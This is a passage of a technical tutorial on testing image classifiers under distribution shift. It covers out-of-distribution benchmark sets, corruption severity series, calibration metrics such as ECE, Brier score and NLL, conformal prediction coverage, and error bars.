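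For shifts between places, the usual source is WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the training and test images come from different hospitals, wildlife cameras or regions. In one of these datasets, Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to predict whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) used it to compare an ordinary network with one designed to handle rotated images consistently. The second network was 2.25 points more accurate overall and did better on nine of ten hospital slides, by up to 8.81 points. An average over sites can hide differences that large, so a hospital that wants to use the classifier needs its accuracy on slides like the hospital's own.

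A natural shift usually changes many things at once, so the cause of a bad result is rarely clear. Some datasets help a little. SVSF, a collection of shop-front photographs described in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), lets a tester vary the camera, the year and the country.

When a test set covers only some of the classifier's classes, the tester must evaluate the clean images on the same classes. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, and choosing among 200 is easier than choosing among 1,000. Dropping the other 800 outputs also raises confidence, because softmax then divides by a smaller sum. The cat photograph with logits of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox had a confidence of 0.84. Dropping the dog class raises it to 0.95. A tester who drops classes only for the shifted images could therefore see confidence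 rise under a shift just because of the dropped classes.

### Test sets of new classes

Researchers divide new-class sets into near and far. *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far sets as also differing visibly in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near. Both datasets contain small photographs of objects from the same larger collection, but CIFAR-100 shows other things, such as apples and bottles. SVHN is far because its images of house numbers also differ in style.

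OpenOOD has become the standard collection. It was needed because papers on OOD detection had been using all sorts of datasets. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, charted the test sets in more than 100 papers from leading conferences, they found no consistent pattern. Their version of the suite has these sets:

| Classifier trained on | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
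| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, or a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes from the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images chosen by hand.

In the last row, "near" means that existing methods found the set hard to detect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues defined it this way because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other subjects are close to them. Near sets are therefore harder by definition on ImageNet. For the CIFAR classifiers, the sets are grouped by what the images show, so near sets need not be harder.

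Far test sets are usually easier than near ones. The suite's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. With low confidence as the uncertainty score, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.0% on near sets and 90.7% on far sets, and an ImageNet classifier reached 76.0% and 85.2%. But for CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 80.3% on near sets and 77.8% on far sets. A tester who runs only the near sets, assuming the far ones are easier, would miss this reversal.

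OpenOOD v1.5 also supplies separate unknown images for tuning. Many detection methods have adjustable settings, which several earlier papers tuned on the same unknown images they later tested on. For the CIFAR classifiers, the suite sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and none of those classes appears in the test.

Recent work still relies on these definitions. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses the official near and far sets and adds "extreme" sets where a benchmark has none. It does the same with *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical counterpart that includes 503 tissue slides from ten domains. However, the abstract of *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes performance on conventional benchmarks as saturated and proposes harder ones. In 2023, the best combination of methods that Zhang,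 Yang and colleagues tried was close to saturation on the far ImageNet sets, at 96%, but the best result on the near sets was 82%.

### Ranking unknown classes by difficulty

Dividing test sets into two groups gives a coarse scale of difficulty. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) instead uses eleven levels of difficulty, set separately for each classifier being tested.

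They take their unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, the full collection of roughly 21,000 classes, after removing the 1,000 that the classifier knows and others that overlap with these. They also drop any class with fewer than 200 images. From each remaining class they draw 200 images at random, using 150 to estimate how difficult the class is and 50 for the test.

The difficulty of an unknown class c is the average confidence that the classifier gives to the first 150 images:

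difficulty(c) = (1/150) · (sum of the confidences on the 150 images).

A class on which the classifier's average confidence is 0.8 is harder to detect than one on which it is 0.3, because 0.8 looks more like an ordinary prediction. Galil and colleagues sort the classes from easiest to hardest and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time, so that each position gives a group. They keep eleven groups, spaced 10 percentiles apart from easiest to hardest, and number them as levels 0 to 10. Level 5 has median difficulty. Each level has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, the same as ImageNet's validation set.

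They built such a series for 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Detection became worse as the level rose, until at level 10 every classifier was close to guessing. The decline is expected, because the levels sort classes by the same confidence that is then used to detect them. A tester can still learn how quickly detection declines and whether a different score slows the decline, which a single average would hide. For the best network, a large vision transformer, replacing confidence with a score called ODIN improved AUROC by only 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. For some other networks, ODIN made detection worse as difficulty rose.

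As long as the score stayed the same, the ranking of the best networks changed little between levels, so a few levels are usually enough for choosing between networks. In the corruption tests, by contrast, the ranking changed as severity rose.

A few unknown classes were hard for every classifier. The viceroy butterfly differs from the monarch, an ImageNet class, by a black line across its hindwing, and all 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Most classes, however, appeared at all eleven levels, depending on the classifier. Difficulty thus depends mainly on the combination of class and classifier, so it is hard to build one set that is difficult for every classifier. An earlier attempt, ImageNet-O, consists of unknown images chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them. All the other networks that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than ResNet-50,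 and many did quite well.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues have two objections to the ranked series. Building one means running the classifier on almost all of ImageNet-21k, which takes a lot of computing. The levels also contain different images for different classifiers and scores, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. The second objection seems right for a public leaderboard. If network A detects 80% at its level 5 and network B detects 75% at its own, B may have faced classes that A would also have found hard. But someone deciding whether one particular classifier is safe to use doesn't need identical images across networks. The ranked series shows how that classifier does on the unknown classes it finds hardest, and a fixed set may contain few of those.

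Level 6 contains different animals and objects from level 5, apart from those in the overlap between windows. The levels therefore do not form a gradual shift, and a drop between them can't be traced to any one change in the images.

### Can corruptions stand in for natural shifts?

Corrupted images require almost no effort to make, whereas people have to take and label new photographs. If a classifier's performance on corrupted images predicted its performance on natural shifts, testers could skip most of the sets above.

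Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial examples, which an attacker has changed slightly to fool the network. The natural conditions were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and several sets of video frames.

The difficulty is that a more accurate network tends to do better everywhere. In their example, one network falls from 80% on the standard images to 75% on the shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy under the shift, but the first lost far less. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks with ordinary training and plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard one. After a rescaling of both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. If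 β(x) is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a standard accuracy of x, then

effective robustness = (accuracy on the shifted set) − β(accuracy on the standard set).

Suppose the line predicts 64% on ImageNetV2 for networks that score 76% on ImageNet. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points, while one with the same ImageNet score and 64% on ImageNetV2 has none.

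On ImageNetV2 the line accounted for practically all the variation between ordinary networks (r² = 1.00), and on ObjectNet for 95% of it. For the remaining networks, which had special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues then compared robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on the natural sets:

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
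| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues saw no correlation on ImageNet-A. The higher correlations for video make sense if video frames suffer from motion blur and compression, as many do, but they leave the reason open. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on the natural sets better than the average did, but training on these corruptions gave no substantial effective robustness on those sets.

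Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, ended up slightly below the line.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* was partly a reply to an early version of these findings, which had relied on ImageNetV2 and video. It introduced ImageNet-R and a training method called DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. In Taori and colleagues' own analysis of ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with a second augmentation method was 11.2 points above the line. This large effect shows that synthetic changes during training can help with a natural shift, but it was measured on images such as paintings and toys,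 and it doesn't change the near-zero correlation on ObjectNet. Both findings fit the view that synthetic changes help when they disturb the same image features as the natural shift.

Laugros and colleagues asked whether a better choice of corruptions would better predict accuracy losses on natural test sets. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, putting two in the same category if training on one made a network robust to the other. Then they drew 1,000 random selections with three corruptions from every category, and measured how well each predicted the losses of 21 networks on five natural sets. The average correlation was 0.75, while neither ImageNet-C nor its companion set, ImageNet-P, averaged more than about 0.70. However, both older sets were better predictors of losses on one of the five, ImageNetV2 (at least 0.86, compared with 0.79). The average correlation fell from 0.74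 to 0.68 as the selections became more lopsided, with several corruptions from one category and few from another.

These correlations look much stronger than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, without correcting for general accuracy. If better networks lose less both under corruption and on ImageNetV2, the two losses will correlate even if no network has any special robustness. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the networks' standard accuracies were comparable, but their 21 networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large one trained on extra images, so I expect general accuracy still accounts for some of the correlation.

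Later work has mostly strengthened the finding about training data. *Feature contamination* (2024) notes that CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, is known for its robustness on natural test sets, including all five in the table above. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the source of this robustness by training CLIP models on different parts of a web collection, using only natural photographs, only renditions such as drawings and paintings, or a mixture. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained only on natural photographs was much closer to ordinary ImageNet networks. On test sets of natural photographs, the choice of training images made hardly any difference. ImageNet-R is therefore not much of a shift for a network that has already seen plenty of drawings.

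All these studies measured accuracy. There is a further reason not to rely on corruptions alone when evaluating confidence. Su and colleagues found that confidence fell much less on unfamiliar subtypes than on corrupted images that reduced the network's accuracy by the same amount. Testing on increasingly severe corruptions can therefore make a classifier's confidence look more responsive than it will be on sharp photographs of unfamiliar things.

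### How a test set can mislead

Some "unknown" images show classes the classifier was trained on. A Places365 picture labelled as a street, for example, may contain a car, which is a CIFAR-10 class. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out 1,305 Places365 images and 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because of such overlaps. Leaving them in lowers the score of a good detector. If 20% of the unknown images show known classes, a perfect detector of new classes will rank the other 80% correctly and do no better than chance on the 20%, so its AUROC will be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A detector that only recognises which dataset an image came from could score 100%.

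Comparing class names won't find every overlap. Galil and colleagues also removed broader and narrower versions of known classes ("bear" when the classifier knows "brown bear"), objects that usually appear together (a pool table and pool balls), and duplicates under different code numbers, such as a second class of hens. They kept the viceroy butterfly because an expert can tell it from a monarch, but their code lets users leave such look-alikes out. That choice depends on the application, since a classifier used for a butterfly survey has to tell the two apart, while one used to sort a photo album probably doesn't.

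Image files can also reveal which dataset they came from. Two once-popular sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, contain obvious traces of resizing, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues exclude them because these traces make detection trivial. MNIST digits are grey, so a score that measured only colour would separate them from most CIFAR-10 photographs. Compression matters for label-preserving sets too. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues used a version saved with JPEG settings similar to those of the original ImageNet, so that a difference in compression would not be mistaken for a difference in content.

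A useful control is a set of images of known classes that come from the same source as the images of unknown classes and are processed identically. If the score flags both sets equally often, it is responding to the source.

Overlap with the training images makes a shift look milder than it is. *Benefit of Structured Representations* trained networks on one collection of pet photographs and tested them on another, Tsinghua Dogs, after removing 501 images that were byte-for-byte identical in both. Training on outliers, meaning images that the network learns to treat as unknown, creates a subtler overlap. In OpenOOD v1.5, the best CIFAR-100 result on the near test sets, 88.3%, came from a method trained on outliers that resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. The same method reached 81.4% on the far sets, where several methods trained without outliers did better.

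Finally, a single dataset cannot represent all abrupt shifts. On ImageNet, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images, measured inside the network, reached 90.2% on the far sets, compared with 85.2% for plain confidence. On the near sets, it reached 71.1%, compared with 76.0% for confidence. Someone who tested only one group would pick the wrong score for the other. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) built several benchmarks from ImageNet and Places365, using different rules for which classes count as known. They also found that how well a detection method seemed to work depended on the rule.

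### A procedure for choosing test sets

1. Write down the changes the classifier is likely to meet, and decide for each whether the right answer will still be on its class list. If a particular change is coming, such as a new scanner, collect and label images from it. A few hundred of these are worth more than a large public set that shows something else.

2. For label-preserving shifts, take at least one recollected set, one with another style or viewpoint, and one from another place if the classifier will travel. For ImageNet classifiers, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are a reasonable start. Find out whether the training images already included the new style.

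3. For new classes, run all the near and far sets that OpenOOD lists for the training data, and report each one separately. If the decision concerns a single ImageNet classifier, add a few levels of the difficulty-ranked series, including a high one.

4. Search for duplicates of training images, remove overlapping classes, and look through a random sample of a few hundred "unknown" images by eye.

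5. Resize and compress all images in the same way, and run the control with known classes from the same source. Use the same list of classes for clean and shifted images.

6. Tune on separate images, and keep one test set untouched until the end. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which tries to predict a classifier's mistakes, does this by testing on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R and holding back ObjectNet.

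7. Run a severity series as well. It can show which kind of damage a classifier is sensitive to and where its accuracy begins to fall, and a natural test set can show neither.

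## Measuring uncertainty as severity rises

Every image in a severity series still belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so a tester can compare the predicted probabilities with the correct labels at every level. The usual measures are expected calibration error, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood. Each is incomplete, and averaging any of them over the severities also loses information about how it changes as severity rises.

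### Three ways to score probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (images in the bin / all images) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right. The other 40 fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, with an average confidence of 0.65, and 28 are right. Accuracy is 0.90 in the upper bin and 0.70 in the lower one, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in each bin, and the ECE is 0.05. Over all 100 predictions, average confidence (0.83) and accuracy (0.82) differ by only 0.01, because the classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, and the two gaps partly cancel. If a classifier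 is overconfident in every bin, the gaps don't cancel, and its ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy.

ECE does not depend on how well the classifier tells the classes apart. A classifier that ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies has an ECE of zero. ECE also has no sign, so the tester should note separately whether confidence is too high or too low.

Ovadia and colleagues report ECE because it is popular and intuitive, but they also use two proper scoring rules. With a proper scoring rule, a classifier gets its best average score by giving the true probabilities, so ignoring the image doesn't pay. One of the two is the Brier score. For a single image and K classes,

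Brier score = (1/K) · sum over classes of (probability of the class − t)²,

where t is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The clear cat photograph had probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, which gives a score of 0.013. If the animal had been a dog, the score would have been 0.50. Some papers leave out the division by K, which makes their scores K times as large.

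The average Brier score of a test set splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

"Uncertainty" here depends only on how common each class is in the test set. Resolution measures how far the true class frequencies among images with the same predicted probabilities differ from the overall frequencies, and higher is better. Reliability is the squared gap between those images' predicted probabilities and their true class frequencies, so lower is better, despite its name.

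As an example, a cat-or-dog classifier might be given 100 photographs, half of them of cats. When the photographs are clear, it gives 50 of them a 0.9 probability of being a cat, and 40 of those are cats. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 of those are cats. In fog, it gives the same probabilities, but the first group contains only 30 cats and the second contains 20. The last column shows what would happen if the classifier adjusted its probabilities to match the fraction of cats in each group.

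| | Clear | Fog, same probabilities | Fog, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for "cat" | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| True share of cats | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reliability | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.305 | 0.24 |

A severity series uses the same photographs at every level, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score stays constant, and any rise in the score must come from resolution or reliability. Here the score rises by 0.14, of which 0.08 is lost resolution, which adjusting the probabilities cannot restore, and 0.06 is worse reliability, which an adjustment could repair. The total alone doesn't show this split, so the parts are worth reporting. With many classes, estimating them requires binning, which causes the same problems as it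 does for ECE.

The Brier score is also insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. The squared error for the right class is almost the same whether the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 (0.98 and 1.00, respectively).

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) separates these two cases clearly. For one image it is

NLL = −ln(probability of the right class),

which is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 for 0.0001. The clear cat photograph scores 0.17. A classifier that gives all K classes the same probability scores ln K, or 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so anything above that is worse than admitting ignorance.

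Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities. Suppose 990 of 1,000 images each have an NLL of 0.1, and on the other ten the model gives the right class a probability of one in a million, for an NLL of 13.8 each. The average is 0.24, and more than half of it comes from the ten images. If NLL rises sharply between two severities and the Brier score hardly changes, a few confident mistakes are the likely reason.

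These scores can show differences between methods that accuracy does not. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the accuracies of the uncertainty methods they compared were hard to tell apart, but the Brier scores differed significantly.

### Why a curve and not an average

Consider two invented classifiers, both overconfident in every bin at every severity:

| Severity | A: accuracy | A: confidence | A: ECE | B: accuracy | B: confidence | B: ECE |
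|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 94% | 0.03 | 80% | 94.2% | 0.142 |
| 2 | 85% | 91% | 0.06 | 75% | 89.2% | 0.142 |
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 0.12 | 66% | 80.2% | 0.142 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 53% | 67.2% | 0.142 |
| 5 | 40% | 70% | 0.30 | 36% | 50.2% | 0.142 |
| Average | 70.2% | 84.4% | 0.142 | 62% | 76.2% | 0.142 |

Both have an average ECE of 0.142, but they need different remedies. B's confidence falls exactly as fast as its accuracy and is always 14.2 points too high. If the gap is the same on clean images, the developer can measure it there and correct it once for all severities. A's accuracy falls by 51 points and its confidence by only 24. On clean images, A probably looks almost perfectly calibrated, so a correction fitted there would change little. Its confidence has to respond more strongly to the damage itself. (How well the various calibration methods achieve this is a matter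 for a later section.)

The average also treats all five severities as equally common. If they make up 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of a camera's images, A's expected ECE is 0.056 and B's is still 0.142. Readers need the ECE at each severity to do this calculation for other mixes of conditions. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports its results at each severity. The failure points described earlier serve a similar purpose for single images.

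Pooling corruptions within a severity can hide just as much. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) puts all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions into one test set per severity. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from each of two corruptions, all with a confidence of 0.75. If 60% of the noisy images and 90% of the brightened ones are classified correctly, each corruption has an ECE of 0.15. Together, 75% are correct, so the pooled ECE is zero. With fixed bins, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the separate values. ECE should therefore be computed for each corruption first. Ovadia and colleagues did this and drew a box plot at each severity, showing the quartiles over 16 corruptions and the best and worst of them.

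The horizontal axis also needs care, because severity 5 doesn't damage images equally across corruptions. One alternative is to plot average confidence against accuracy, with one point for each combination of corruption and severity. If a classifier's average confidence matches its accuracy, its points lie on the diagonal, however the severity levels are spaced.

The plot should show both accuracy and calibration, since neither predicts the other well. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image encoders, networks that turn scans and photographs into features for a classifier. Across 43 test results, the loss of calibration under corruption correlated only moderately (r = 0.63) with the loss of discrimination (the ability to separate the classes). Two encoders still separated skin lesions well while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094.

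Accuracy can even improve while calibration gets worse. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, compared methods that adapt a network to unlabelled test images as they arrive. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, one method, PEA, raised a transformer's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% but also raised its ECE from 10.1% to 18.0%. On ImageNet-C, ECE rose from 11.5% to 33.4%, though on CIFAR-10-C it fell slightly. The researchers were comparing PEA with their own method and ran each experiment only once, but differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone.

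### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The best-known scores for ImageNet-C don't use confidence at all. Corruption error, as described earlier, is the sum of a classifier's five error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's. Relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. If E_s is the classifier's error rate at severity s of one corruption, A_s is AlexNet's, and E_0 and A_0 are their error rates on clean images, then

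relative corruption error = [(E_1 − E_0) + … + (E_5 − E_0)] / [(A_1 − A_0) + … + (A_5 − A_0)].

The plain version measures how many mistakes the classifier makes under corruption, and the relative version how many the corruption adds.

A classifier can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Under impulse noise, AlexNet's average error rises from 43.5% on clean images to 92.3%, an increase of 48.8 points. ResNet-50's corruption error of 83% corresponds to an average error of 76.6%, which is 52.7 points above its clean error of 23.9%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet under the noise, but its error increases more, so its relative corruption error is about 108%. Under the brightness corruption, ResNet-50 does better on both measures, with a corruption error of 57% and a relative corruption error of about 64%.

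Hendrycks and Dietterich give these averages over the 15 corruptions:

| Network | Clean error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images and fewer on corrupted ones. Someone choosing a network for bad weather should look at the plain score, because they care about the number of mistakes. The relative score is more useful for testing whether a new training method made a network more robust or just more accurate in general.

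The relative score has two weaknesses. First, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy as the images get worse, so its relative corruption error is zero, which only a classifier that improves under corruption can beat. Second, when AlexNet loses little accuracy, as with brightness (13 points), small changes in a classifier's error change the ratio a lot.

"Mean corruption error" also has two meanings. *VITA* (2022) explains that on the CIFAR sets it is the average error over all corruptions and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's error. A value of 20% therefore means that the classifier gets one image in five wrong on the CIFAR sets, but that it makes one fifth as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet-C.

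Both scores are averages over severity, so they have the drawbacks of average ECE. They also depend only on errors, so classifier A from the invented example would get the same corruption error even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

### Prediction sets and their coverage

A classifier can also answer with a set of classes, such as "cat or dog". The share of images whose set contains the right class is the coverage. A common way to build sets with a chosen coverage, say 90%, is split conformal prediction:

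1. Take n labelled images that the classifier didn't train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the right class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) · 0.9, rounded up. With 1,000 images, that is the 901st smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new image, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

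If q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. The set for the clear cat photograph (0.844, 0.114 and 0.042) is just "cat", and the set for the blurred one (0.547, 0.331 and 0.122) is "cat or dog".

On average over calibration sets, the prediction sets for new images contain the right class at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the classifier is. But the proof requires that calibration and test images be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. A threshold chosen on clean images has no guarantee for foggy ones, so the tester has to measure coverage at each severity.

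Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a 152-layer ResNet in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They set the threshold on 1,000 clean ImageNet images, aiming for 90% coverage, and repeated the corruption test with 200 random draws of those images. On clean images, coverage was 90%, with 1.8 classes per set. Under Gaussian noise, coverage fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5.

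They also tried thresholds that leave room for a shift. One version allows every score to move by 0.002 and 2% of the images to change arbitrarily. It also adds a margin of 3.4 percentage points in case the 1,000 calibration images are unrepresentative. In effect, it takes the score at about the 95.4th percentile, where the ordinary method takes the 90th, and adds 0.002. This kept coverage above 90% at severities 1 and 2 for noise, motion blur and fog, but not beyond. At severity 1 of motion blur, the median set size was 6.8 classes. The user has to choose the size of the allowance in advance, and a severity curve shows how far a given choice reaches. (Other methods adjust the threshold as images arrive, which matters for shifts over time.)

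Prediction sets often don't grow as images get worse. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) altered the appearance of CIFAR-10 images and added noise of increasing strength, with a target coverage of 80%. For comparison, they also set a threshold using labelled images with the same damage.

| Noise strength | Coverage with clean threshold | Classes per set | Classes per set with matching threshold |
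|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 5.06 |

At the strongest noise, the sets would have had to contain about five of the ten classes to reach 80%, but they contained fewer than one on average. The average can be below one because a set is empty when no class scores well enough to pass the threshold.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports the share of empty sets on ImageNet-C. The last column is coverage divided by the share of non-empty sets.

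| Corruption and severity | Coverage | Classes per set | Empty sets | Non-empty sets with the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% | 90% |
| Brightness, 5 | 74.6% | 1.36 | 10.3% | 83% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% | 72% |
| Contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% | 22% |

An empty prediction set is at least a visible warning, and a system can respond by passing the image to a person. At severity 5 of the contrast corruption, it would pass on three quarters of the images. The rest would get sets that look like normal answers, but most of those would be wrong. Coverage alone doesn't distinguish empty sets from wrong answers.

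Other ways of building sets fail by making them too large. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add classes from most to least probable until their probabilities total a threshold such as 0.9. If corruption spreads the probability thinly over a thousand classes, APS has to include hundreds of them, while the first method returns an empty set because no class passes its threshold of 0.15.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested APS on three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. The models were CLIP and two similar networks, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. With thresholds from clean ImageNet images and a target of 0.90, the average coverage over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur was:

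| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.905 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| SigLIP | 0.885 | 0.700 |

On clean images, the sets had 5 to 12 classes on average. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, they had 146 to 271, depending on the model, and SigLIP's coverage was still only 0.53. A set of over a hundred classes that contains the right one about half the time is of little use. Thresholding the probability of each class, as in the four steps above, gave coverage of only 0.15 to 0.32 under strong corruption.

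CLIP performs best in this table, but its sets were also the largest on clean images (11.5 classes, compared with 5.0 for SigLIP). Some of its coverage under corruption may come from spreading its probability more widely even on clean images. A severity plot for prediction sets therefore needs curves for coverage, average size and the share of empty sets.

### Error bars for the curves

A full run on CIFAR-10-C produces 750,000 predictions, from 10,000 photographs, 15 corruptions and five severities. Small differences between classifiers are less reliable than they would be with 750,000 independent predictions, because each photograph appears 75 times and a classifier's results at the five severities of one corruption tend to be correlated. For example, a classifier that handles severity 3 of motion blur well will probably handle severity 4 well too.

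The tester should therefore resample whole corruptions, keeping all five severity levels of each together. The tester draws 15 times at random from the 15 corruptions, allowing repeats, and recomputes the whole curve from that sample. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each severity form the interval.

The standard error of a model's average accuracy across corruptions depends heavily on whether the predictions or the corruptions are treated as the sample. The unadapted transformer that Sabour and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5 had an average accuracy of 61.6%, ranging from 42% on Gaussian noise to about 86% on brightness. With 10,000 images for each of the 15 corruptions, treating all 150,000 predictions as independent gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. This figure applies only to these exact corruptions, and it ignores the fact that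 the same photographs are used for each one. Treating the 15 corruptions as the sample gives a standard error of about 4 points, which indicates how much the average might change with a different selection of similar corruptions.

Comparisons between two classifiers should use the difference on each corruption, because the same corruptions are hard for both. The standard error of PEA's 14.1-point gain, computed from these differences, is about 3 points. PEA gained about 1 point on brightness and 42 on contrast, so contrast alone contributes almost 3 of the 14.1 points.

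The 15 corruption types amount to fewer than 15 independent samples, since the three kinds of noise behave much alike. Resampling the four broad groups instead would account for this, but four are too few for a useful interval, so it is more honest to show the groups separately.

To estimate how the results would change with other photographs, the tester should resample photographs and keep all versions of each one together. Few studies do this. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to predict how much accuracy a network loses on CIFAR-10-C and a related set of image sequences. They acknowledge that they did not resample by source photograph and that their intervals ignore the dependence between results that share a network design or a training run.

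ECE also overstates miscalibration on small test sets, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 20 predictions in a bin, each with a confidence of 0.8, on average 16 will be right. The actual number will often be 14 or 18, and the typical gap is 0.07. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. With 300 images spread over 15 such bins, the ECE would be about 0.07 despite perfect calibration. With 30,000 images, it would be about 0.007.

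This bias can grow with severity. On clean images, most of a good classifier's predictions fall in the top bin. Corruption spreads them over many bins, and the random error is largest where accuracy is near 50%. A perfectly calibrated classifier could therefore appear less well calibrated as severity rises. Using fewer, wider bins reduces the bias, but overconfident and underconfident predictions can then cancel within a bin. Ovadia and colleagues point out that with equal numbers of images in each bin, the estimation error is roughly the same across bins.

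A simulation can show how much of the measured ECE is due to chance. The tester treats each confidence as the true probability of being right, randomly marks each image "right" or "wrong" with that probability, and computes the ECE of the simulated results. Repeating this a few hundred times at each severity gives the range of ECE values that perfect calibration would produce, and only measured values above that range are evidence of miscalibration.

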